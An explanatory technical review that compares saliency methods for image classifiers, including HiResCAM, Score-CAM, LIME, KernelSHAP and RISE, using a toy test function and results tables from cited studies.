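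If a network's last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, each value in a HiResCAM heatmap is guaranteed to be exactly what that position adds to the class score. The score in such a network is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the gradient equals the weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

Draelos and Carin also showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from a ResNet variant without global average pooling. For most of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM heatmaps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). HiResCAM is exact for this network, so the heatmaps that looked better were the less accurate explanations. Draelos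 and Carin argue that nobody should judge an explanation by its overlap with the object, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods. Many of these methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change the weights.

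Grad-CAM++ uses only positive derivatives and gives some positions more influence than others:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij β_ij^k · ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_ij^k)

Grad-CAM++ calculates each β from second and third derivatives of the score. If a feature map has a gradient of 2 in one place and −2 in another, Grad-CAM averages them to zero and the map contributes nothing to the heatmap, whereas Grad-CAM++ can keep it. According to Eshghi and colleagues, this helps when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. But Grad-CAM++ still applies one weight to the whole map, so it can highlight positions where the gradient is zero.

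LayerCAM gives every position its own weight:

L_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_ij^k) · A_ij^k )

Like HiResCAM, it therefore gives zero in the example above. Because its weights are local, it can also produce usable heatmaps at earlier layers, and users can combine the fine detail in these heatmaps with the deeper layers' evidence for the class.

LayerCAM's heatmaps depend little on the classifier, so they can't explain much about why it chose a label. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random numbers in a network that identifies brain tumours. LayerCAM's heatmaps from before and after the change had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. This may be because LayerCAM discards negative gradients, which HiResCAM keeps.

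Finer-CAM changes the score being explained instead of the weights. It explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, such as two bird species, so that features the classes share cancel out. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved localisation for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM on a collection of bird photographs.

### Score-CAM: weights from masked images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object to gradient weights because a large weight doesn't always mean a large effect. For one photograph, they took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and gave the network only the region that each map highlighted. The map with the largest weight, which highlighted the head, raised the target score the least.

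Score-CAM measures this effect directly. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask H_k, which darkens the image X wherever the feature map is weak. The network then scores the masked image, and Score-CAM compares the result with the score of a baseline X_b:

C_k = S_c(X ⊙ H_k) − S_c(X_b)

A softmax over the feature maps turns these differences into weights, and the rest is the same as in Grad-CAM. Score-CAM is partly a perturbation method, since it alters the image and measures how the score changes. It still needs access to the network's feature maps, so it isn't a black-box method. It is also slow, because each feature map needs its own forward pass and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues timed it at 7.5 seconds per image on a smaller network, compared with 0.9 seconds for Grad-CAM.

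Suppose the test function has three feature maps, each responding to one pixel. At (1, 1, 1), the masked images are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which score 1, 1 and 0. With a black baseline, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the heatmap is (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). Score-CAM therefore credits the first two pixels despite the saturation that makes Grad-CAM fail here. However, the irrelevant third pixel also gets some credit, because a softmax weight is never zero.

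Wang and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of each photograph's pixels that the heatmap ranked highest. The probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. On 500 other photographs with fairly small objects, 63.7% of the Score-CAM heatmap lay inside the object's box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. The first test favours Score-CAM, which chooses its weights by running the network on similarly masked images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not use the first test's measure because a 2024 paper identified a flaw in it.

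### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A heatmap built from one weight per feature map can even highlight parts of the image that have no effect on the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by training a network similar to VGG-16. They fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of the final 14-by-14 grid to the first fully connected layer. The remaining rows draw on large, overlapping areas of the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence the score. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

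They then made 100 collages with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen strip. They also generated 100 pictures of one animal stacked on another with an image generator. The table gives the size of the heatmap in the unseen strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of the size of the whole heatmap. A correct heatmap would score 0 and a uniform one about 49.

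| Method | Collages | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects fur responds to both animals. If its feature map gets a positive weight because of the upper animal, the heatmap highlights the lower one too. Score-CAM uses no gradients but has the same problem, because it also applies each weight to a whole map. Eigen-CAM, which displays the main pattern in the activations without considering the class, did worse than a uniform heatmap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem exists before training in a simple network with one convolutional layer, random weights and more than 20 filters. The expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including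 the half that the network can't use.

HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradient is zero in the disconnected rows. At the last layer, LayerCAM's formula would also give zeros there, though the study didn't test it. But HiResCAM's heatmap was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and the network can use pixels in more than half of that area. A blank region in a HiResCAM heatmap therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image.

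### SVD-Fusion CAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM as a compromise between Grad-CAM, which averages away all the spatial detail in the gradient, and HiResCAM, which keeps all of it. They arrange the gradient as a table G with one row for each position and one column for each feature map. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this table into a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

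G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u describes where a pattern lies on the grid, each v describes which feature maps it involves, and σ is its strength. The method keeps only the first one to three patterns and multiplies this simplified gradient by the activations, cell by cell. Keeping every pattern would give HiResCAM.

The method also combines heatmaps from two layers with different grids. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ·H·W cells on an H-by-W grid. Pituitary tumours in the brain scans covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of the deepest layer's 8-by-8 grid, so no choice of weights could place them precisely. On a 30-by-30 grid they occupy 12.7 cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding the finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells of the coarse one.

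They tested the method on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The first two columns below show how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the target. The last column shows how much the brighter part of the heatmap overlapped the object's bounding box.

| Method | Peak on tumour | Peak on object | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
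| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 84.8% | 39.8% |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 94.7% | 26.1% |

Most of the gain on tumours comes from adding the second layer. The method takes only 3% longer than Grad-CAM. Its overlap with objects is poor because the boxes cover 44% of a photograph on average, and a concentrated heatmap fills little of such a box. On the brain scans, the two-layer version also did worse than HiResCAM when the team removed the highest-ranked pixels first. The score averaged 0.51 during removal, compared with 0.44 for HiResCAM, where lower is better. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural images that removal creates.

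A heatmap can locate an object better without explaining the classifier more faithfully. The strongest pattern holds only 30% to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), and SVD-Fusion CAM locates objects better partly because it discards the rest. Even with two layers, the brightest point missed the tumour in more than half the scans. It landed on 75.1% of meningiomas but only 23.6% of gliomas, although the two types are similar in size. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use that swelling, in which case a heatmap that correctly highlighted it would count as a miss.

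## Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

All the methods so far need the network's gradients, weights or feature maps. Perturbation methods can work from its outputs alone.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square across photographs to find out whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's label changed to "tennis ball".

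The heatmap shows how much the score falls for each position of the square. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 25 positions in each direction, so the map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image.

On the test function, covering one pixel at a time gives the heatmap (0, 0, 0), because pixels 1 and 2 carry duplicate evidence. With a square two pixels wide, covering pixels 1 and 2 lowers the score by 1, while covering pixels 2 and 3 doesn't change it. If each pixel gets the average fall over the squares that covered it, the heatmap is (1, 0.5, 0). Pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the function, but pixel 2 gets half as much as pixel 1, only because it is next to pixel 3.

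### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes regions in many random combinations and fits a simple formula to the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including classifiers of text. For an image it works as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
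2. LIME makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels covered. A list z records each selection, with 1 for a visible superpixel and 0 for a covered one.
3. The classifier returns its output f(z) for each copy, usually the probability of the class.
4. Each copy gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original, so copies with few covered superpixels count more.
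5. LIME fits a weighted sum g(z) = β₀ + Σ_j β_j z_j by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies.

The coefficient β_j is the attribution of superpixel j. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a few superpixels (ten in their image examples) using the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The standard software now makes 1,000 copies of the image, covers each superpixel in each copy with probability 1/2, and fits all the coefficients with a slight penalty on large ones. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

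For the test function, treat each pixel as a superpixel and cover it with black. There are only eight possible masks, so LIME can use them all. With equal weights, β₁ is the average score with pixel 1 visible minus the average with it covered, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Pixel 2 also gets 0.5 and pixel 3 gets 0. The intercept β₀ is 0.25:

| Visible pixels | Score | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
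| Only one of them | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The attributions are sensible, but the fitted formula is wrong by 0.25 for every mask, because no weighted sum can level off at 1. The user's choice of proximity weights, which define what counts as "local", also determines how much credit duplicate evidence gets. With the standard software's default weights, the attributions shrink to about (0.23, 0.23, −0.01). If the weights favour the original image more strongly, the attributions approach the zeros that one-at-a-time occlusion gives.

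Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that superpixels can't express every reason for a label. For example, the presence or absence of a superpixel doesn't explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro".

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In an image the players are superpixels. Imagine revealing them one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in score when it appears. A superpixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

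φ_i = Σ_S |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where M is the number of superpixels and S runs over every set that excludes i. In the test function, whichever of pixels 1 and 2 appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the explanation must match the classifier's output for the original image. Second, a feature absent from the input must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall, a condition called consistency. They call the values SHAP when f(S) is the expected output given the features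 in S.

An exact calculation needs the score of every combination, and 60 superpixels have about 10¹⁸ of them. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, gets the values from LIME's own regression by dropping the penalty and changing the weights. A mask with k visible superpixels gets

π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of masks with k visible superpixels. The weight is infinite for the empty image and the full image, which forces the fitted formula to match both scores exactly. With three pixels, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. On the test function, the infinite weights force the intercept to be 0 and the attributions to add up to 1, and the best fit to the six masks is again (0.5, 0.5, 0). With ten superpixels, a mask with one visible superpixel has 70 times the weight of a mask with five. LIME's weights, by contrast, always decrease with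 distance from the full image.

KernelSHAP still relies on a random sample when there are many superpixels. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) adds ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate their uncertainty.

### What LIME converges to on images

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. If the proximity weights are nearly equal, the limit is

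β_j = 2·(E[f | superpixel j visible] − E[f])

where E is the average over the random masks. For pixel 1 of the test function, this is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Their proof that LIME gets close to the limit asks for a number of copies that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, and they acknowledge that this guarantee is weak when there are many superpixels.

They also applied LIME to a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), even one that contains only a sliver of the shape. With five superpixels, each gets 1/16 and the total is only 0.31, whereas Shapley values would give each 1/5. A LIME coefficient can therefore be small because the segmentation cut up an important object.

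For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights λ_u, original values ξ_u and replacement values r_u, the limit is

β_j = Σ_u λ_u·(ξ_u − r_u), over the pixels u in superpixel j

This is the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions in the superpixel, with the replacement image as the baseline. Deep networks aren't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels from LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images per data set. They divided the number of superpixels that both methods chose by the number that at least one chose. On CIFAR-10, this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On ImageNet photographs, it ranged from 0.35 for InceptionV3 to 0.43 for MobileNetV2, while random choices would give 0.05. Integrated Gradients needed 20 gradient calculations, and LIME needed 1,000 runs of the classifier. The link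 between the methods depends on a smooth classifier. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives zeros while LIME still works.

### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME draws a new random sample of masks on each run, so the fitted coefficients differ between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this sampling noise. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability has since become its most frequent criticism. Fixing the random seed makes the heatmap repeatable, but another seed could still give a different one.

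The segmentation strongly affects how much the runs differ. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into 16 types. It compared Quickshift and SLIC, two programs that group pixels by colour and position, with boxes around the text and with plain grids. Agreement is the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column gives the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's formula accounts for.

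| Regions | Agreement between runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Fewer regions mean fewer coefficients to estimate, so the runs agree sooner. But a stable explanation can still be poor, and even the best formula in the table leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

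Poorly chosen regions can also hide a fault in the classifier. Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals their type, and classifiers are known to use it as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents by hand. When the regions were text boxes, LIME ranked the code most important in 15 of them. SLIC merged the small code with the blank paper around it, and the code then ranked among the top five regions in only five of those 15 documents, with an average rank of about 39 in the other ten.

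Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on three convolutional networks. They scored each heatmap by covering the image in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once starting with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first case minus the average in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better. "Average fall" means the original output minus the average output with the segment covered.

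| Altered copies | Average fall | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment covered at a time | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 random masks | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 400 random masks | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

The three formulas tie in the first row because they all rank the segments by the same drops in the output. LIME and SHAP do badly with 50 random masks, probably because they must estimate about 50 coefficients from 50 scores. With thousands of masks, the choice of formula matters little. Published comparisons of LIME and SHAP may therefore reflect differences in segmentation and sampling more than differences between the methods.

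Most remedies change either the sampling or the regions. *Green LIME* chooses the altered copies by the statistical design of experiments instead of at random. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) reviews older fixes, including S-LIME, which estimates how many copies a stable result needs, and BayLIME, which adds prior knowledge to the regression. It also introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces superpixels with the objects and parts found by Segment Anything, a large segmentation network. These regions look natural to people, but the classifier may divide the image differently. *Explaining with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman) builds the regions from the classifier instead, which gives up LIME's advantage of treating the classifier as a black box.

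### What replaces the removed pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a program can only remove a region by replacing it with something else. For the test function, the attributions depend heavily on this filling. Black gives LIME and Shapley attributions of (0.5, 0.5, 0). With mid-grey (0.5 for each pixel), the score stays at 1 even when every pixel is covered, and all the attributions are zero. Blurring also gives zeros here, as it did for Blur IG, and so does filling each pixel with its own average colour. By default, LIME fills each superpixel with its average colour, which has the same weakness on any patch of nearly uniform colour.

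For a real network, the covered image may also be unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50. As more patches were removed, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image covered, most of its predictions had little to do with what remained, an effect they call missingness bias. A fall in the "dog" score may therefore mean that the network has lost evidence for a dog, or that the black squares have pushed its prediction towards an unrelated class.

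This bias carries over to LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME heatmaps for the ResNet using eight different colours to fill the removed regions, and the top regions for different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out regions in the order LIME ranked them for this network changed its labels no faster than blacking them out in random order.

### Sampling and inpainting

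Prediction difference analysis replaces a patch with many plausible alternatives and averages the results. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed it for images from a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The probability of class c without patch w is

p(c | rest) = Σ_w p(w | rest)·p(c | rest, w)

The older method drew each replacement independently of the rest of the image. Zintgraf and colleagues instead sampled a 10-by-10-pixel patch to fit the pixels around it, within a 14-by-14 window. They compared the results on a scale of log odds:

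evidence = log₂[p/(1 − p)] − log₂[q/(1 − q)]

where p is the original probability and q the average after replacement. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 counts as 3.5 on this scale, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 counts as only 0.5. This makes the measure sensitive even when the classifier is very confident. Each pixel gets the average evidence over all the patches that contain it.

With conditional sampling, the maps were more focused on the object, because a patch that its neighbours predict well hardly changes. This can also be a drawback. If pixels 1 and 2 of the test function always appear together in the data, sampling pixel 1 from its neighbours restores it, so the method gives it a score of zero. The method is also slow. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 overlapping patches, and ten samples of each take over 460,000 forward passes. Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending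 on the network.

Modern inpainting networks can replace larger regions with realistic content. Plain colours may not be enough, because a flat patch can still reveal an object through its outline. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested LIME on one photograph of a band-aid, and it did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of eight plain fillings. Their method, LILI, which uses the inpainting network LaMa, ranked it first.

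They compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network. LILI and LIME-G both inpainted an extra 5 pixels around each superpixel they covered. They measured realism as the distance between altered and real images in the activations of InceptionV3, the classifier they were explaining, so lower is better. They measured agreement between ten runs on the ranking of the ten strongest superpixels, with 1 for identical rankings.

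| Method | Distance from real images | Agreement between runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | 9.0 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.4 |

The older inpainting network produced less realistic images than flat colour did, so inpainting isn't always an improvement. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME, perhaps because the content it paints into one superpixel depends on which others are missing. On a measure based on the class probability after cropping the image to the highlighted region, LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting and LIME −1.63, where lower is better. The gain is modest given how much the scores varied between images.

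Good inpainting can also put the removed object back. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa painted them back in from small traces at the edge of the mask. Extending the mask by 8 pixels hid the traces, and the class probability fell as it should. But a wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring superpixels, which makes their effects harder to separate.

### Leaving patches out

Another option is a vision transformer, which can run with some of its patches missing. Jain and colleagues deleted patches from a small transformer, ViT-S. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it often kept its original label with much of the image gone. When the label did change, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. Removing the regions that its own LIME explanation ranked highest changed its labels faster than removing random regions or those chosen by LIME for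 other networks.

The two models in the comparison differed in both architecture and how patches were removed, since the ResNet was given blacked-out patches while the transformer had its patches deleted. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that a transformer is also biased when patches are blacked out. Their transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but changed the label to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. The advantage therefore comes largely from deleting the patches. Deletion requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only submit images can't do it.

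Retraining is the main alternative for a convolutional network. When Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, its predictions became much more stable under masking, and its LIME explanations began to outperform random ones. But these explanations describe the retrained network, not the original.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only its scores z for masked images:

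corrected scores = Wz + b

W and b are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the full image as often as possible. With this correction, LIME and SHAP ranked the important regions of brain scans more accurately. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one. However, the training target stays "tumor" even when the mask hides the tumour, so the correction could also compensate for a real loss of evidence. LIME would then underestimate the tumour's importance.

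## RISE and optimised masks

LIME and Shapley values usually start from a segmentation of the image, and a bad segmentation can spoil the heatmap. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers the image with random soft-edged masks instead. Like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs. Other methods optimise a single mask, for example to find the smallest region that keeps the "dog" score high.

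### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average class probability over all the random masks that keep it:

R(u) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1]

Here x is the image, M is a mask with 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each covered one, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Trying every mask is impossible, so the program draws N of them and calculates

R(u) ≈ 1/(p·N) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u)

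where p is the chance of keeping a pixel. In other words, RISE adds up the masks, each weighted by the score that the network gave the masked image. Score-CAM also scores masked images, but it takes its masks from the network's feature maps.

Each mask takes three steps to make:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that there are no sharp edges.
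3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

A 7-by-7 grid of cells that are each on or off has 2^49 possible masks, whereas switching every pixel independently would give 2^50,176, far too many to sample well. Small changes to individual pixels can also make a network's score jump erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues chose 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50 by trial, and each mask requires one forward pass.

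In one example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Why an irrelevant pixel gets 0.75

On the test function, with each pixel kept half the time, RISE gives (1, 1, 0.75). Every mask that keeps pixel 1 or pixel 2 scores 1, and three quarters of all masks keep at least one of them, so the average score over all masks is 0.75. Pixel 3 makes no difference, so the masks that keep it have the same average.

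An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the average score of a masked image instead of zero. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) likewise describes RISE as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. This background level depends on the share of pixels the masks keep. Pixel 3 gets 0.99 if they keep 90% and 0.19 if they keep 10%. The level also varies between photographs, because some objects remain recognisable under heavy masking and others don't. A value of 0.75 can mark an irrelevant pixel in one map and the most important pixel in another, so only differences within a map are meaningful. Values below the background level mark pixels that lower the score when visible. Subtracting 0.75 from the three values and doubling the result gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which are LIME's coefficients with equal weights.

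Random sampling adds noise. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, not the actual number. If 2,060 of 4,000 masks keep pixel 1, its score is 1.03 instead of 1. With plain on-off masks, the typical error from this is about 0.016. That is small compared with a difference of 0.25, but differences in a real photograph can be much smaller. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps have a noisy background, especially when the objects vary in size.

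They compared the methods on ImageNet with two scores. Deletion is the average class probability as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, so lower is better. Insertion is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
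|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE was best throughout, but it also used the most computing time. On ResNet-50 it made 8,000 passes, while LIME made 1,000 and the sliding square made 441. Some of RISE's lead over LIME may come from its larger sample.

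### Searching for one mask

RISE spends most of its passes on masks that reveal little individually. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a single informative mask. Each mask value m(u) runs from 1, which leaves the pixel alone, to 0, which blurs it heavily. In what they call the deletion game, the program minimises

λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + f_c(masked image)

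The first term penalises the size of the blurred area, and the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The third is the probability of the class after blurring. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms, and β, usually 3, makes the penalty disproportionately larger for steep changes. The reverse task, called a preservation game, is to find a small region that keeps the probability high when everything else is blurred.

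Anyone can test such a mask by applying it to the photograph. In a photograph of a truck, another method's heatmap highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the optimised mask lowered it substantially. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars.

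### Sufficient and destroying regions

The two games can produce very different results for the same photograph. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

In their photograph of several seals, the sufficient region was a small patch showing part of one seal's face and whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident from this patch, though a person would have struggled to recognise it. The destroying region was much larger, because it had to remove the evidence from every seal.

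As with the seals, either pixel alone is sufficient for the test function, while the smallest destroying region contains both. A program that reports only one sufficient region therefore picks arbitrarily between two correct answers and leaves out the duplicate evidence. The reverse holds for min(x1, x2), where a sufficient region must contain both pixels and removing either one destroys the score. Dabkowski and Gal therefore look for one mask whose region is sufficient on its own and whose removal destroys the score.

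### Masks that exploit the network

An optimiser that can set each mask value freely can lower the score without removing any recognisable evidence, because tiny changes to many pixels add up, as they do in adversarial examples. If removing any one of 25,000 pixels lowers a class score by 0.01, dimming them all by 1% lowers the score of a roughly linear network by about 25,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2.5. This can change the label, though a person would hardly see the difference.

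Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely alters a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising it. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks drew swirls along the rim of a cup. Another should have deleted a pole but left it in place and added sharp marks to the sky. These masks reveal the network's weakness to unusual patterns, but little about how it classified the original photograph.

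Smoothing the mask is the simplest defence. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, which leaves too little detail for a finely tuned pattern. They also shift the image randomly by a few pixels during the search so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment, and they prefer blurring to a flat colour because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. To test the masks, they turned them into on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probabilities fell quickly with all three, so the masks were not tied to one kind of damage. However, smooth masks did poorly on very small objects.

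FGVis, which Wagner, Köhler and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the mask at full resolution and constrains the hidden units instead. Removing evidence should weaken the network's responses to the original image, whereas artefacts often work by creating new responses, so during the search FGVis blocks the gradient through any unit whose activation would exceed its value for the original image. This allows masks as fine as single pixels, but it may also exclude some real effects, such as a unit becoming active because the mask removed something that had been suppressing it.

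### A perturbation method that needs gradients

Both 2017 methods need the classifier's gradient, although the papers' titles refer to black boxes. Fong and Vedaldi's search evaluated the gradient 300 times per image in their experiments. It tests each mask by perturbing the image, then uses backpropagation to decide how to change the mask. A hospital with access only to the outputs of a vendor's classifier could run RISE but not this search.

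Saturation is again a problem when masks are found by gradient search. On the test function, with black for removed pixels and a size penalty of 0.1 per pixel, the best deletion mask removes pixels 1 and 2, for a total loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for removing nothing. A search that starts from the intact image never finds this mask, because the score's gradient is zero there and the size penalty only discourages removing pixels. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by starting from a circle in the centre of the photograph, just large enough to suppress 99% of the score.

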